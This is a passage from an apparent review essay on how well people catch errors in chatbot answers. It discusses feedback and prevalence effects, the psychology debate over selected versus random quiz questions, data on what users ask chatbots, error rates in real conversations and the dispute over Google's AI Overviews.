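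When the errors were highlighted, people thought much less of the chatbot but did not become more suspicious of its correct statements, whose accuracy they rated 2.55 in the first experiment and 2.79 in the second. The highlighting showed them which statements to doubt, so they had no need to doubt the rest. The comparison is rough because Law and colleagues recruited different people for each experiment and presented the second as fact-checking. Still, a drop of almost two points in people's opinion of the chatbot is hard to attribute to recruitment alone.

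### Learning from feedback

Participants who find out whether each answer was right can learn a lot in one session. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions with answers from a simulated AI. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether they were correct. The questions concerned invented events, such as the discovery of a painting in a hidden vault, so participants had little to judge by except the confidence percentage shown with each answer.

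The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it reported higher confidence when it was right. One group saw only these normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The second group bet less on average (5 cents against 7 cents) and gave fewer correct verdicts (78% against 89%).

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers from one to nine. One lowered bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. Participants who saw nine were still less accurate more than 20 questions after the last one, giving correct verdicts 84% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none.

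The researchers treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own verdicts, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. Lower bets therefore show that people had become less sure when to believe the AI, not necessarily that they believed it less.

The fall in correct verdicts is more important for studies of error detection. After the burst of errors, the AI's confidence was again a good guide to whether its answers were right, but participants apparently made less use of it. A burst of errors can therefore reduce participants' sensitivity as well as change their criterion. Adversarial question selection could have the same effect if the model sounds confident on the questions it fails. Participants who received feedback would learn that a confident tone does not indicate a correct answer, even if it is a useful clue on ordinary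 questions.

Epping and colleagues tested feedback more directly in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images. Of the rest, 20% showed blast cells for every user. The researchers varied whether users answered yes or no or gave a probability and, separately, the share of blasts in the images with feedback. When that share was also 20%, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts they got no feedback on and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When it was 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms.

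The users seem to have applied what they learned from the feedback to images without feedback. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because raising the share of blasts in the feedback images to 50% also raised the share across all images from 20% to 30%. A chatbot study would have the same problem if it gave feedback on some questions and measured detection on others.

These results also show how far people's criteria are from the best one given by the formula. The miss and false alarm rates in the 20% group imply a d′ of about 1.5. With that sensitivity and an error share of 20%, the formula gives a detection rate of 43% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The users detected 60% to 65% of blasts and raised two or three times as many false alarms as the formula gives. They were reluctant to report a rare target, but less reluctant than they needed to be to get the most verdicts right.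 The changes in the first table are therefore probably larger than a study of real users would find.

### Telling participants that the model is usually right

Researchers can also set expectations through instructions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which 75% of its answers were right. Some earlier experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do, used an adviser that argued for the right answer exactly half the time. People who always defer to such an adviser do badly. Recchia and colleagues point out that this design cannot show whether people go wrong because they know a usually reliable model's answer.

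In the first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person gave a probability for each option, discussed the question with the model and then revised the probabilities. The researchers had recorded the model's answer beforehand, and it was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. After the discussion, participants typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

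Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and they did not greatly overtrust the model. Across all questions, they multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 3.8, whereas someone with no opinion who learns that an adviser is right 75% of the time should multiply them by 3. Even so, participants ended with 71% of the questions right, compared with 75% for the model alone.

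Participants reached the right answer on 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Those 40 are the clearest cases of people catching an error, only about 21% of the questions the model had got wrong.

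Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards its answer than the others did and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more. This is consistent with the arguments mainly making people warier. In a study where the model was wrong on 50% of the questions, showing the arguments might have looked clearly successful, because wariness would have helped on twice as many questions.

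In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the model's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a group whose members earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people who confirm those may become more confident in the whole answer. But online sources may also mislead people on the same questions that mislead a model. Ten freelancers who did the research without seeing the model's answers were right just as often overall (73%), but their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong would be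 the most useful comparison. No group received a different description of the model, so the studies cannot show how much the instruction itself contributed.

### Whether a high error share raises or lowers measured detection

The direction of the bias depends first on whether participants can find out that errors are common. If researchers announce an error share of 50% or give feedback after each answer, participants have reason to object more readily than in everyday use, so the study will tend to overstate everyday detection. Visual search experiments and the DiagnosUs experiment support this, although they involve images instead of written answers.

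Participants who get no feedback and aren't told what share of the answers is wrong may keep the expectations they arrived with, as the people who saw only statements in the experiments by Law and colleagues apparently did. A study can then contain many errors and still measure roughly how often people would catch the same errors in everyday use. Most of the chatbot experiments described earlier gave participants no feedback, so this may apply to many of them. Errors that participants can spot unaided are an exception, because each one they spot works as feedback.

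Even with feedback, the effect depends on how much prior experience people have and how long the session lasts. The next table shows detection rates in a study where half the answers are wrong, for a person with a d′ of 1.5 who has found 5% of a chatbot's past answers wrong. The person estimates the error share from the past and study answers combined, then uses the criterion that fits that estimate.

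| Past answers the person remembers | Detection rate before the study | After 8 answers with feedback | After 60 answers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, of which 1 was wrong | 11% | 39% | 67% |
| 100, of which 5 were wrong | 11% | 20% | 46% |

In an eight-question study, the more experienced user has barely begun to adjust. After 60 questions, both users are much more suspicious than at the start, so a long study with feedback measures their ordinary behaviour less well. Real people may learn faster or slower than this, and the bids in the diagram experiment suggest they can be slow. Attention also has more time to wander in long sessions, which would lower detection.

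A study with many errors can also understate everyday detection. This is likely if the instructions make the AI sound more reliable than participants would otherwise have assumed, if a run of confident errors makes them stop using a clue that normally works, or if mistakes matter less in the study than in ordinary life. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, so people look harder for rare targets when they have something to gain. Someone who expects one answer in ten to be wrong might catch 24% of the errors in a quiz with nothing at stake, but 77% at home when the answer concerns a child's medicine.

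## An earlier dispute over selected questions in research on confidence

Psychologists argued for years about how the selection of questions affects studies of people's confidence in their own general knowledge. From the 1970s, experimenters asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Amazon or the Nile is longer, and had participants state how sure they were of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Someone who is 75% sure of each of 100 answers should get about 75 right. Participants usually got fewer right than their confidence implied, and psychologists called the gap overconfidence. Rewards, clearer instructions and warnings did little to reduce it, and many researchers concluded that human judgement has a built-in bias.

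Critics replied that much of the gap came from how the questions were selected. If they were right, a similar objection might apply to studies that show people the questions an AI gets wrong.

### Cues that usually work

The critics drew on Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who argued in the mid-twentieth century that researchers should sample the situations in an experiment as carefully as they sample the people, an approach he called representative design. People learn from their surroundings which signs indicate which facts. An experiment can show how well they have learned this only if the signs are about as reliable in the experiment as outside it.

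Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory of confidence on this idea in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. According to the theory, people asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants first try to remember the populations. If they can't, they look for a cue, a fact associated with a large population, such as being a state capital or having a team in the Bundesliga, the top division of German football. They start with the most reliable cue and stop at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. They choose the city that the cue suggests is larger, and their confidence equals the share of such pairs for which they have found the cue to be right. If no cue helps, they guess and report 50% confidence.

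The football cue was right for 91% of the pairs of large West German cities in which only one city had a Bundesliga team in the 1988/89 season. Suppose a person sees 100 of these pairs at random, follows the cue each time and reports 91% confidence. They get 91 right, so their confidence is accurate. An experimenter then writes a 20-question quiz from the same 100 pairs and, to make it challenging, includes all nine exceptions and 11 of the others. The person follows the cue again with the same confidence and scores 55%. The experimenter records overconfidence of 36 percentage points, even though the person's confidence was accurate across all 100 pairs.

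Quiz writers have good reason to use exceptions, which test the limits of what people know. One question in this literature is whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. Most people choose Islamabad because capitals are usually large, but Hyderabad is much larger. Another is whether New York or Rome is farther north, and almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Few quiz writers would ask the same about Berlin and Rome, because most people would get it right.

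Peter Juslin made a similar objection in a 1994 paper, attributing overconfidence to the informal way in which experimenters picked questions from almanacs. Neither he nor Gigerenzer and colleagues needed to assume that experimenters meant to trick participants, because experimenters who like surprising facts can pick too many questions with unexpected answers without intending to.

### German cities drawn at random

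According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, no earlier study of confidence had defined a population of general-knowledge questions and drawn from it at random. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other, which gave 300 questions. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered these, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. In a second experiment, 97 new students answered general-knowledge questions and questions about 210 pairs from a new draw of 21 cities.

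| Experiment | Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| 1 | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 2 | Selected general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| 2 | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence almost disappeared on the random pairs. In the first experiment, the students' accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on the random pairs than on the selected questions, but their confidence was only 4 points higher. They apparently judged each question by cues they had learned elsewhere and adjusted little for how the questions had been selected. Even when they reported complete certainty, they were right 90.8% of the time on the random pairs and 72.4% on the selected questions.

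The fresh draw in the second experiment was a useful check, because a few unusual cities could have shifted the result. The 300 pairs were made from only 25 cities, so each city appears in 24 of them.

In the first experiment, the researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered a prize for the best performance to half. Neither step reduced overconfidence, and the prize made students who had not received the warning slightly more confident. Changing the questions had a far larger effect than the warning or the prize.

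After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the selected questions, their estimates were only about one too low on average, although they had been overconfident about the individual answers. On the random pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge their total by what they know about quizzes, which usually contain tricky questions. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) later criticized researchers for routinely assuming that different kinds of overconfidence have the same causes, an assumption these results give reason to doubt.

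The same split could occur in a study of AI errors. Participants might suspect that the researchers have included many wrong answers and still believe each one when they read it. Asking participants at the end how many answers were wrong is therefore a poor substitute for asking about each answer.

### Selection or difficulty

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that a simpler explanation for the comparison was that the random city pairs were easier. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had already reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on harder sets of questions, where they score below about 75%, and underconfident on easier ones. This is called the hard–easy effect. The students had scored 72% on the city pairs and only 53% on general knowledge, so the effect alone would predict much more overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions.

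Griffin and Tversky then drew pairs of US states at random and asked participants which had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Participants were still overconfident despite the random sampling. On the population questions, they were 75% confident and 68% correct. On voting and education, they did no better than guessing (51% and 49% correct) and were even more overconfident.

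They also had their own explanation of overconfidence, which Tversky (1990) summarised in *Decision Under Conflict*. On this account, people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for instance, the strength is how warm the letter is and the weight is how credible the writer is. People should therefore be overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is modest but solid. In one of his experiments, people predicted how they and someone they had met briefly would behave in a series of games in which each player could cooperate or not. They were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves.

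Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, denied that question selection was the main cause of overconfidence. They conceded that a quiz full of questions like the one about Rome and New York is bound to produce overconfidence, and added that leaving such questions out would produce underconfidence. But they pointed to about 25 sets of randomly sampled questions that Juslin and two colleagues had compiled. Across all the sets, average confidence roughly matched average accuracy, but people were overconfident in all five sets where they scored 65% or less, by 7 percentage points on average, and underconfident in all four where they scored above 78%, by 5 points on average.

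Brenner and colleagues also cited other researchers' findings of overconfidence in tasks where nobody picks the questions, such as doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. In their own experiment, 39 participants read short personality profiles of other students (extrovert, intuitive and decisive, for example) and predicted how those students had answered 78 questions about their habits and preferred jobs. The researchers had chosen the questions to cover a wide range of behaviour rather than to mislead. The participants were 72.1% confident and 59.6% correct. They were just as overconfident when predicting what percentage of a group had given an answer as when predicting one person's answer.

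Gigerenzer and colleagues had anticipated part of this debate. From their random city pairs, they picked 50 that were as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and the students were about as overconfident on these pairs as on general knowledge. They took this as evidence that selection, not the subject of the questions, produces overconfidence. But Griffin and Tversky could equally well attribute the result to difficulty, since the 50 pairs were selected for being hard.

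A 1987 experiment by David Ronis and Frank Yates separates the two explanations better. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of upcoming basketball games. They got more of the general-knowledge questions right, so the hard–easy effect predicts less overconfidence on those questions, but participants were more overconfident on them than on the games. Selection can explain this, because an experimenter can choose questions with surprising answers but cannot know in advance which games will have surprising results.

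### A review of 130 sets of questions

By the late 1990s, researchers had run enough studies to compare selected and random questions of similar difficulty. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) collected results for 95 selected and 35 random sets of two-option general-knowledge questions. They counted a set as random only if the original researchers had defined a population and said they had sampled from it at random.

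| Sets of questions | Number of sets | Correct answers | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | 95 | 64% | 9 |
| All random | 35 | 72% | 1 |
| Hard selected, matched for difficulty | 29 | 65% | 10 |
| Hard random, matched for difficulty | 12 | 65% | 5 |

As the theory of cues predicts, people's average confidence was 73% on both the selected and the random sets, but their accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on the selected set.

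The fairest test compares selected and random questions of equal difficulty. People were twice as overconfident on the selected questions, so the difference in difficulty that Griffin and Tversky pointed to cannot explain the whole effect. But people were also overconfident by 5 points on the hard random questions, so selection cannot explain all of the overconfidence. How much each factor contributes is uncertain, because there were only 12 hard random sets and the studies differed in many other ways.

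Juslin and colleagues argue that much of what remains is not a bias in thinking at all. They give three reasons why hard questions would produce overconfidence even if people judged perfectly:

- The confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%. If people get everything right, their confidence can only match their accuracy or fall short of it, and if they get half right, it can only match or exceed it. Random slips in using the scale therefore look like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.
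- Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so luck affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. If they happen to score 70% on one set and 80% on another, the set with the lower score will look harder and the people will look overconfident on it by 5 points.
- Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related across sets of questions. A set with unusually low accuracy will therefore tend to have confidence closer to the average.

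They corrected for the scale and for luck in 17 random sets from their own laboratory. They corrected for luck with another research team's method, which measures difficulty on one part of the answers and overconfidence on the rest. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 percentage points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, a slope that did not differ significantly from zero.

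The uncertainty around that last figure runs from a slight fall to a rise of 4.7 points, so the data are consistent with a substantial hard–easy effect. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one correction follows another. Their test for a real bias was also demanding, because the bias had to appear across most levels of difficulty. They found no study with random questions in which people scored above 75% and were significantly overconfident. But a bias that affects only hard questions would fail that test, and hard questions are the ones people are most likely to take to an adviser.

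The dispute showed fairly clearly that people look considerably more overconfident on two-option general-knowledge questions when experimenters select them than when they are chosen at random. Some overconfidence remains on hard questions chosen at random, and psychologists disagree about how much of it is real.

### From cues to AI answers

People use a usually accurate chatbot much as the students used the football cue. When they can't recall an answer, they follow a guide that has worked before, and they may trust it about as much as their experience justifies. If researchers then show them only questions on which the chatbot fails, their trust will look excessive. In the second of the film-question studies, for example, unpaid participants with the AI were about 66 percentage points more confident than accurate, a far larger gap than any in the older experiments. But researchers cannot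 use a gap on questions selected for AI failure to estimate how much people overtrust AI on other questions.

The objection applies less directly to detection rates. Overconfidence is measured over all answers, so adding exceptions automatically widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers calculate a detection rate from wrong answers alone. In the football example, the person was 91% sure of the same nine wrong answers in both the 100 random pairs and the quiz. The quiz writer changed the proportion of wrong answers but not how sure the person was of each one. A study of selected AI failures can therefore exaggerate how much people overtrust the AI and still measure their detection rate correctly, as long as the selected errors are about as noticeable as ordinary ones and the number of errors does not make participants more suspicious.

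The selected errors may well be less noticeable. Suppose the same person also sees 100 city pairs for which no cue helps, guesses every time and gets 50 wrong. Over all 200 pairs, they make 59 errors and are on average 56% sure of those answers, since most are guesses. A quiz writer looking for surprising facts will pick the nine exceptions to the football cue, where the person is 91% sure of the wrong answer. Someone who studied only those nine would wrongly conclude that people are very confident in their mistaken beliefs.

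The psychologists in the older dispute had picked questions that mislead people. Researchers could do the same with AI answers by picking the most convincing failures. A confident tone or a link to a source may be a good sign that an ordinary answer is right, so a study made up of exceptions would contain the errors that people are least likely to catch. It is less certain that adversarial question selection has this effect, because a model's wrong answers to questions that mislead it may look either convincing or absurd to a participant. Researchers have to test this separately.

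Griffin and Tversky's argument also applies to AI errors. In their terms, a fluent, detailed reply is strong evidence, and the model's record on similar questions determines the weight of that evidence. If people attend mainly to fluency, they will accept many wrong answers even on questions drawn at random. Replacing selected questions with random ones would then leave much of the problem in place, as it did with the hard questions about US states.

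The comparison between chatbots and cues is also limited. A chatbot can explain and defend its mistake, whereas a cue such as a city's football team comes with no argument about the city's size. The populations of German cities also change slowly, so what the students had learned stayed useful from one year to the next, and researchers could repeat the experiment with a new draw from the same list. But a developer can replace a model at any time, and the questions that the old model got wrong may then produce few errors, as happened with the film questions. Users may also go on distrusting a model that has improved, or trusting one that has become worse. Even a random sample of questions therefore represents ordinary errors only for one model at one time.

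Brenner and colleagues also pointed out that nobody knows how to define the population of questions that makes up a field of knowledge. The list of German cities was easy to sample from, but people seldom need to know whether Solingen is larger than Heidelberg, so a question about a random pair of cities is not typical of daily life. Studies of chatbots can sample from a more natural population, the questions that users send them.

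## What people ask AI systems and how they check the answers

When a study reports a detection rate, readers usually want to apply it to the wrong answers people get in everyday use. Whether the rate applies there depends on what people ask, how often the replies are wrong, and what people do with the replies. Researchers know a fair amount about what people ask, less about how often the replies are wrong, and very little about how many errors users notice.

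Test questions should represent the wrong answers users receive rather than the questions they ask. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot a question it gets wrong 1% of the time, and a thousand people ask one it always gets wrong. Then 10,000 people get a wrong answer to the popular question and 1,000 to the rare one. A researcher who chooses questions because the chatbot fails them would almost certainly pick the rare question and leave out the popular one, which produces ten times as many errors.

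### What people ask

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had unusually good access to real questions because most of them worked at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages. A language model sorted them by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

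| Topic | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | Facts about people and events, products, recipes |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | Drafting, editing, summarising, translating |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | Making or analysing images |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | Programming, calculation, data analysis |

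A request counts as seeking information if everyone should get the same answer, and as seeking practical guidance if the answer should depend on the person. Asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while asking for a training plan to suit your fitness is seeking guidance. Researchers can write a reference answer for the qualifying times but not easily for the training plan, even though the plan may contain false statements.

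Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, looked more directly at how often people ask AI systems questions with checkable answers. They labelled 3,077 real requests for information by hand, trained classifiers on them and ran the classifiers on more than 1.8 million prompts from four collections. About 40% of the prompts were requests for information. Of those, 60% were analytical, meaning that a good reply needs comparison, advice or judgement, and the rest were factoid, meaning that a single verifiable source could settle them.

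Factoid questions therefore made up about 16% of all prompts (40% of 40%). *How2Everything* (2026) cites a similar figure from OpenAI's data: 18.3% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for specific information. So roughly one request in six has the kind of short, checkable answer that most detection experiments rely on. This estimate may be too high, because the factoid examples include "Foods high in protein", which has many acceptable answers.

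Factual errors also matter outside that sixth, because a tutor's explanation, a summary or a piece of advice can contain a false claim. Tutoring alone makes up about 10% of ChatGPT messages. Ceron and colleagues also found that 37% of requests for information concerned sensitive subjects such as health, money, law or personal safety. They put the requests to three models from 2026 and used another model to classify the replies. By that measure, 21.3% of replies to analytical questions lacked suitable caveats or a referral to a professional, compared with 7.3% for factoid questions. Users apparently get fewer reminders to check the answers to analytical questions, which are the hardest to check.

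Both datasets have gaps. The ChatGPT sample covers only consumer plans and leaves out deleted conversations, users who were not logged in and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. It may therefore contain too few private or embarrassing questions. Most of the prompts that Ceron and colleagues classified came from public collections, which differ from ordinary ChatGPT use. According to *How2Everything*, requests for data analysis make up 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations but 1.9% and 5.2% of those in the two largest public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The close match between 16% and 18% may be partly luck.

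### Errors in real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked replies that chatbots had given to real users. They wanted a dataset for testing error-detection software, and objected that existing ones relied on planted errors or borrowed questions. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023.

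The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed unsafe content, duplicates and very short or very long questions. They then grouped conversations with similar questions and dropped the groups about stories and computer code, which left about 25,600 conversations. They took the conversations nearest the centre of each remaining group, in proportion to the group's size. The sample therefore favours typical questions over odd ones and contains no long conversations, in which users might have more chances to notice a mistake.

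Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%). The rate was highest for mathematics and number problems, at 60%. But the definition of an error was broad. Of the 251 errors, 157 conflicted with the facts, 85 with the user's request and nine with the rest of the conversation. In one of the 85, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the reply described what amphetamine is, which any user would see did not answer the question. Only 19.6% of replies (157 of 800) had a factual error.

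Three annotators labelled half of the conversations independently, and one labelled the rest. On the shared half, their agreement was 0.591, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even trained people with time to check often disagreed about whether a reply contained an error, so researchers should not expect ordinary users to match a reference label every time.

Nine errors in AuthenHallu conflicted with the rest of the conversation. Contradictions helped people recognize wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but users will seldom have that clue if contradictions are as rare in ordinary replies as they were in AuthenHallu. However, the exchanges were short, and each error received only one label, so some factual errors may also have contained contradictions.

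The totals also imply that asking a second question was a weak safeguard, at least with the models of 2023, because errors tended to occur in the same conversations. For 163 conversations to contain 251 wrong replies, 88 must have had two and 75 one. If errors had been independent, only about 39 conversations would have had two. Assuming that first and second replies were wrong equally often, a user whose first reply was wrong had about a 70% chance of getting another wrong one, compared with 14% for a user whose first reply was right.

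Some of these users may have been testing the model rather than looking for an answer. For example, one conversation that Ren and colleagues print contains the bat-and-ball puzzle with the prices changed, and the user may well have known the answer already.

Ceron and colleagues put real factoid questions to three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Fact-checking software split each reply into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and judged the claims. Average scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 out of 1, and giving the models web search clearly helped only Gemini. These scores don't measure the share of replies that are free of errors. If each reply makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of replies will contain at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The fact-checking software relies on a language model and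 can itself be wrong.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked by hand a much smaller sample of 50 conversations, drawn at random from PRISM, a dataset of crowd workers' conversations with several LLMs. Most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 replies contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error.

Nine out of 12 is 75%, but with so few replies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The rate also depends on the denominator, since the same nine replies mean that at most 18% of the 50 conversations contained a factual error. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale spent no more than 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time, so some of the errors could be true statements that are hard to source. Because researchers had recruited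 the participants to chat, the topics may not match what people ask when they need something.

The conversations offer rare evidence of whether users noticed the errors. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented titles by real authors. In two cases, a participant choosing between replies picked the one with the most mistakes. Another participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up. A fourth asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, which is a false alarm.

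### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

In 2026, Google and its critics argued over whether an error rate from selected questions applies to ordinary ones. The New York Times asked a startup called Oumi to test AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI's writers screened for ones that models got wrong. The Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

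Google spokesman Ned Adriance objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

In response to the complaint about references, Oumi said that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. But three points is a large difference when only 9% of the answers are wrong. If the overviews correctly answered the roughly 3% of questions that Wei and colleagues found to be ambiguous or badly referenced, nearly a third of the apparent errors in February were actually correct answers.

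The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is stronger, and it also applies to the corrected version, whose questions come from SimpleQA too. The Decoder pointed out in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* that screening questions for failures raises the error rate, and that OpenAI meant SimpleQA for models without internet access. Oumi narrowed the sample further by analysing only overviews whose cited passages it could recover.

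Google's summaries may be no more accurate on ordinary searches than on SimpleQA. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, but many people search for news. The Times article opens with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. People also leave out details, start from false assumptions and ask for advice. These searches could be harder than SimpleQA's questions, though many others are surely easier. Google could measure this better than Oumi by checking its summaries for a random sample of its users' searches.

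The Times article also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation applies the 9% error share from SimpleQA to every search and assumes every search produces an overview, though Oumi's account describes searches that produced none.

Google's objection is about how often the answers are wrong. Oumi used software to run the searches and score the results, so its study involved no users and could not measure whether people notice errors. Even if the error rate on ordinary searches were much lower than 9%, that alone would not show what proportion of the errors people catch.

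Oumi also found that in February, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. A reader who finds no support in the links may therefore be looking at a correct answer. The links can be equally unhelpful when the answer is wrong. One overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and a Wikipedia page it cited gave both years. The error was easier to detect for the man who asked about Hogan, because a headline about the wrestler's death appeared directly below the summary.

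### How asking differs from being tested

Study participants know that each question has a right answer and that someone will score them. They did not choose the topic, and the result rarely affects them. Chatbot users choose their own questions, usually because they don't know the answers, which makes errors harder to spot. But they also ask about their work and hobbies, where they may know enough to catch a mistake that most study participants would miss, as the comics expert did.

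Ordinary questions often depend on the user's own circumstances. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) identifies 972 conversations in which people sought legal guidance from an LLM. In 62.5% of them, people asked about their own rights and options, as in "Can my landlord evict me for this?" In 36.6%, they asked for general information or an explanation, and some conversations contained both kinds of request. The answer to the landlord question depends on the lease, the country and what the tenant has done, and the tenant may have left some of this out.

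A reply can be true in general but wrong for the person who reads it. Ceron and colleagues found that about 9% of replies assumed American laws, institutions or customs when nothing in the question pointed to the United States. Such a reply would be wrong for a tenant in Leeds, but a researcher checking it against an American reference answer would mark it correct. The tenant knows the facts of the case better than the researcher, but may not know enough law to notice the error.

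Personal stakes should make people more careful. Unlike most study participants, users can also follow up by requesting sources, rephrasing the question or pointing out something that looks wrong. But they can stop at the first plausible reply, whereas a participant has to get through every question.

People discover some errors only later, when a recipe fails or an office rejects a form. A study that ends after half an hour would count these errors as missed, so it can understate how many people eventually discover, though by then the errors may already have caused harm.

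### Watching people check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers who used LLMs for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Each participant worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud and was then interviewed. To avoid changing participants' behaviour, Visani Scozzi and colleagues told them beforehand that the study was about seeking information with LLMs, without mentioning checking.

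Participants often checked a reply when it clashed with something they knew. They also checked bold claims that lacked a reference and summaries that did not sound like the paper's authors. Familiar names and concepts reassured them. Prior knowledge can therefore help users catch an error, but it can also lead them to accept a reply that only looks right. People who knew little about a topic varied in how they responded, and one admitted accepting information if it sounded plausible.

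Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted the reply without checking further. One saw that the LLM had written "GPT-4" where the paper discussed GPT-4v, and decided that the difference did not matter. An experiment that records only acceptance would count this as a missed error, even though the participant had noticed it and judged it too small to pursue. People can make that judgement more easily on their own tasks than on a researcher's quiz.

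Six people also put off checking until they needed the material for a paper, thesis or other research. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that newer researchers in particular may never reach the point of checking. Another participant looked up a quotation and found that it was genuine, so they trusted the next two without checking, although the first result was little evidence that the others were genuine.

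Participants' attempts to check answers often failed. One participant asked for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the summary and found nothing, because the LLM had reworded the original. Another discarded a paper because a label wrongly described it as a systematic review.

These participants probably checked more than most people do. Their profession trains them to examine sources, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues had asked them to propose tasks that offered a chance to check. The study does not provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that participants missed. Most decisions not to check are also quick and unspoken, so an observer listening to people think aloud learns mainly about the occasions when someone stopped to think.

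### What people say about checking

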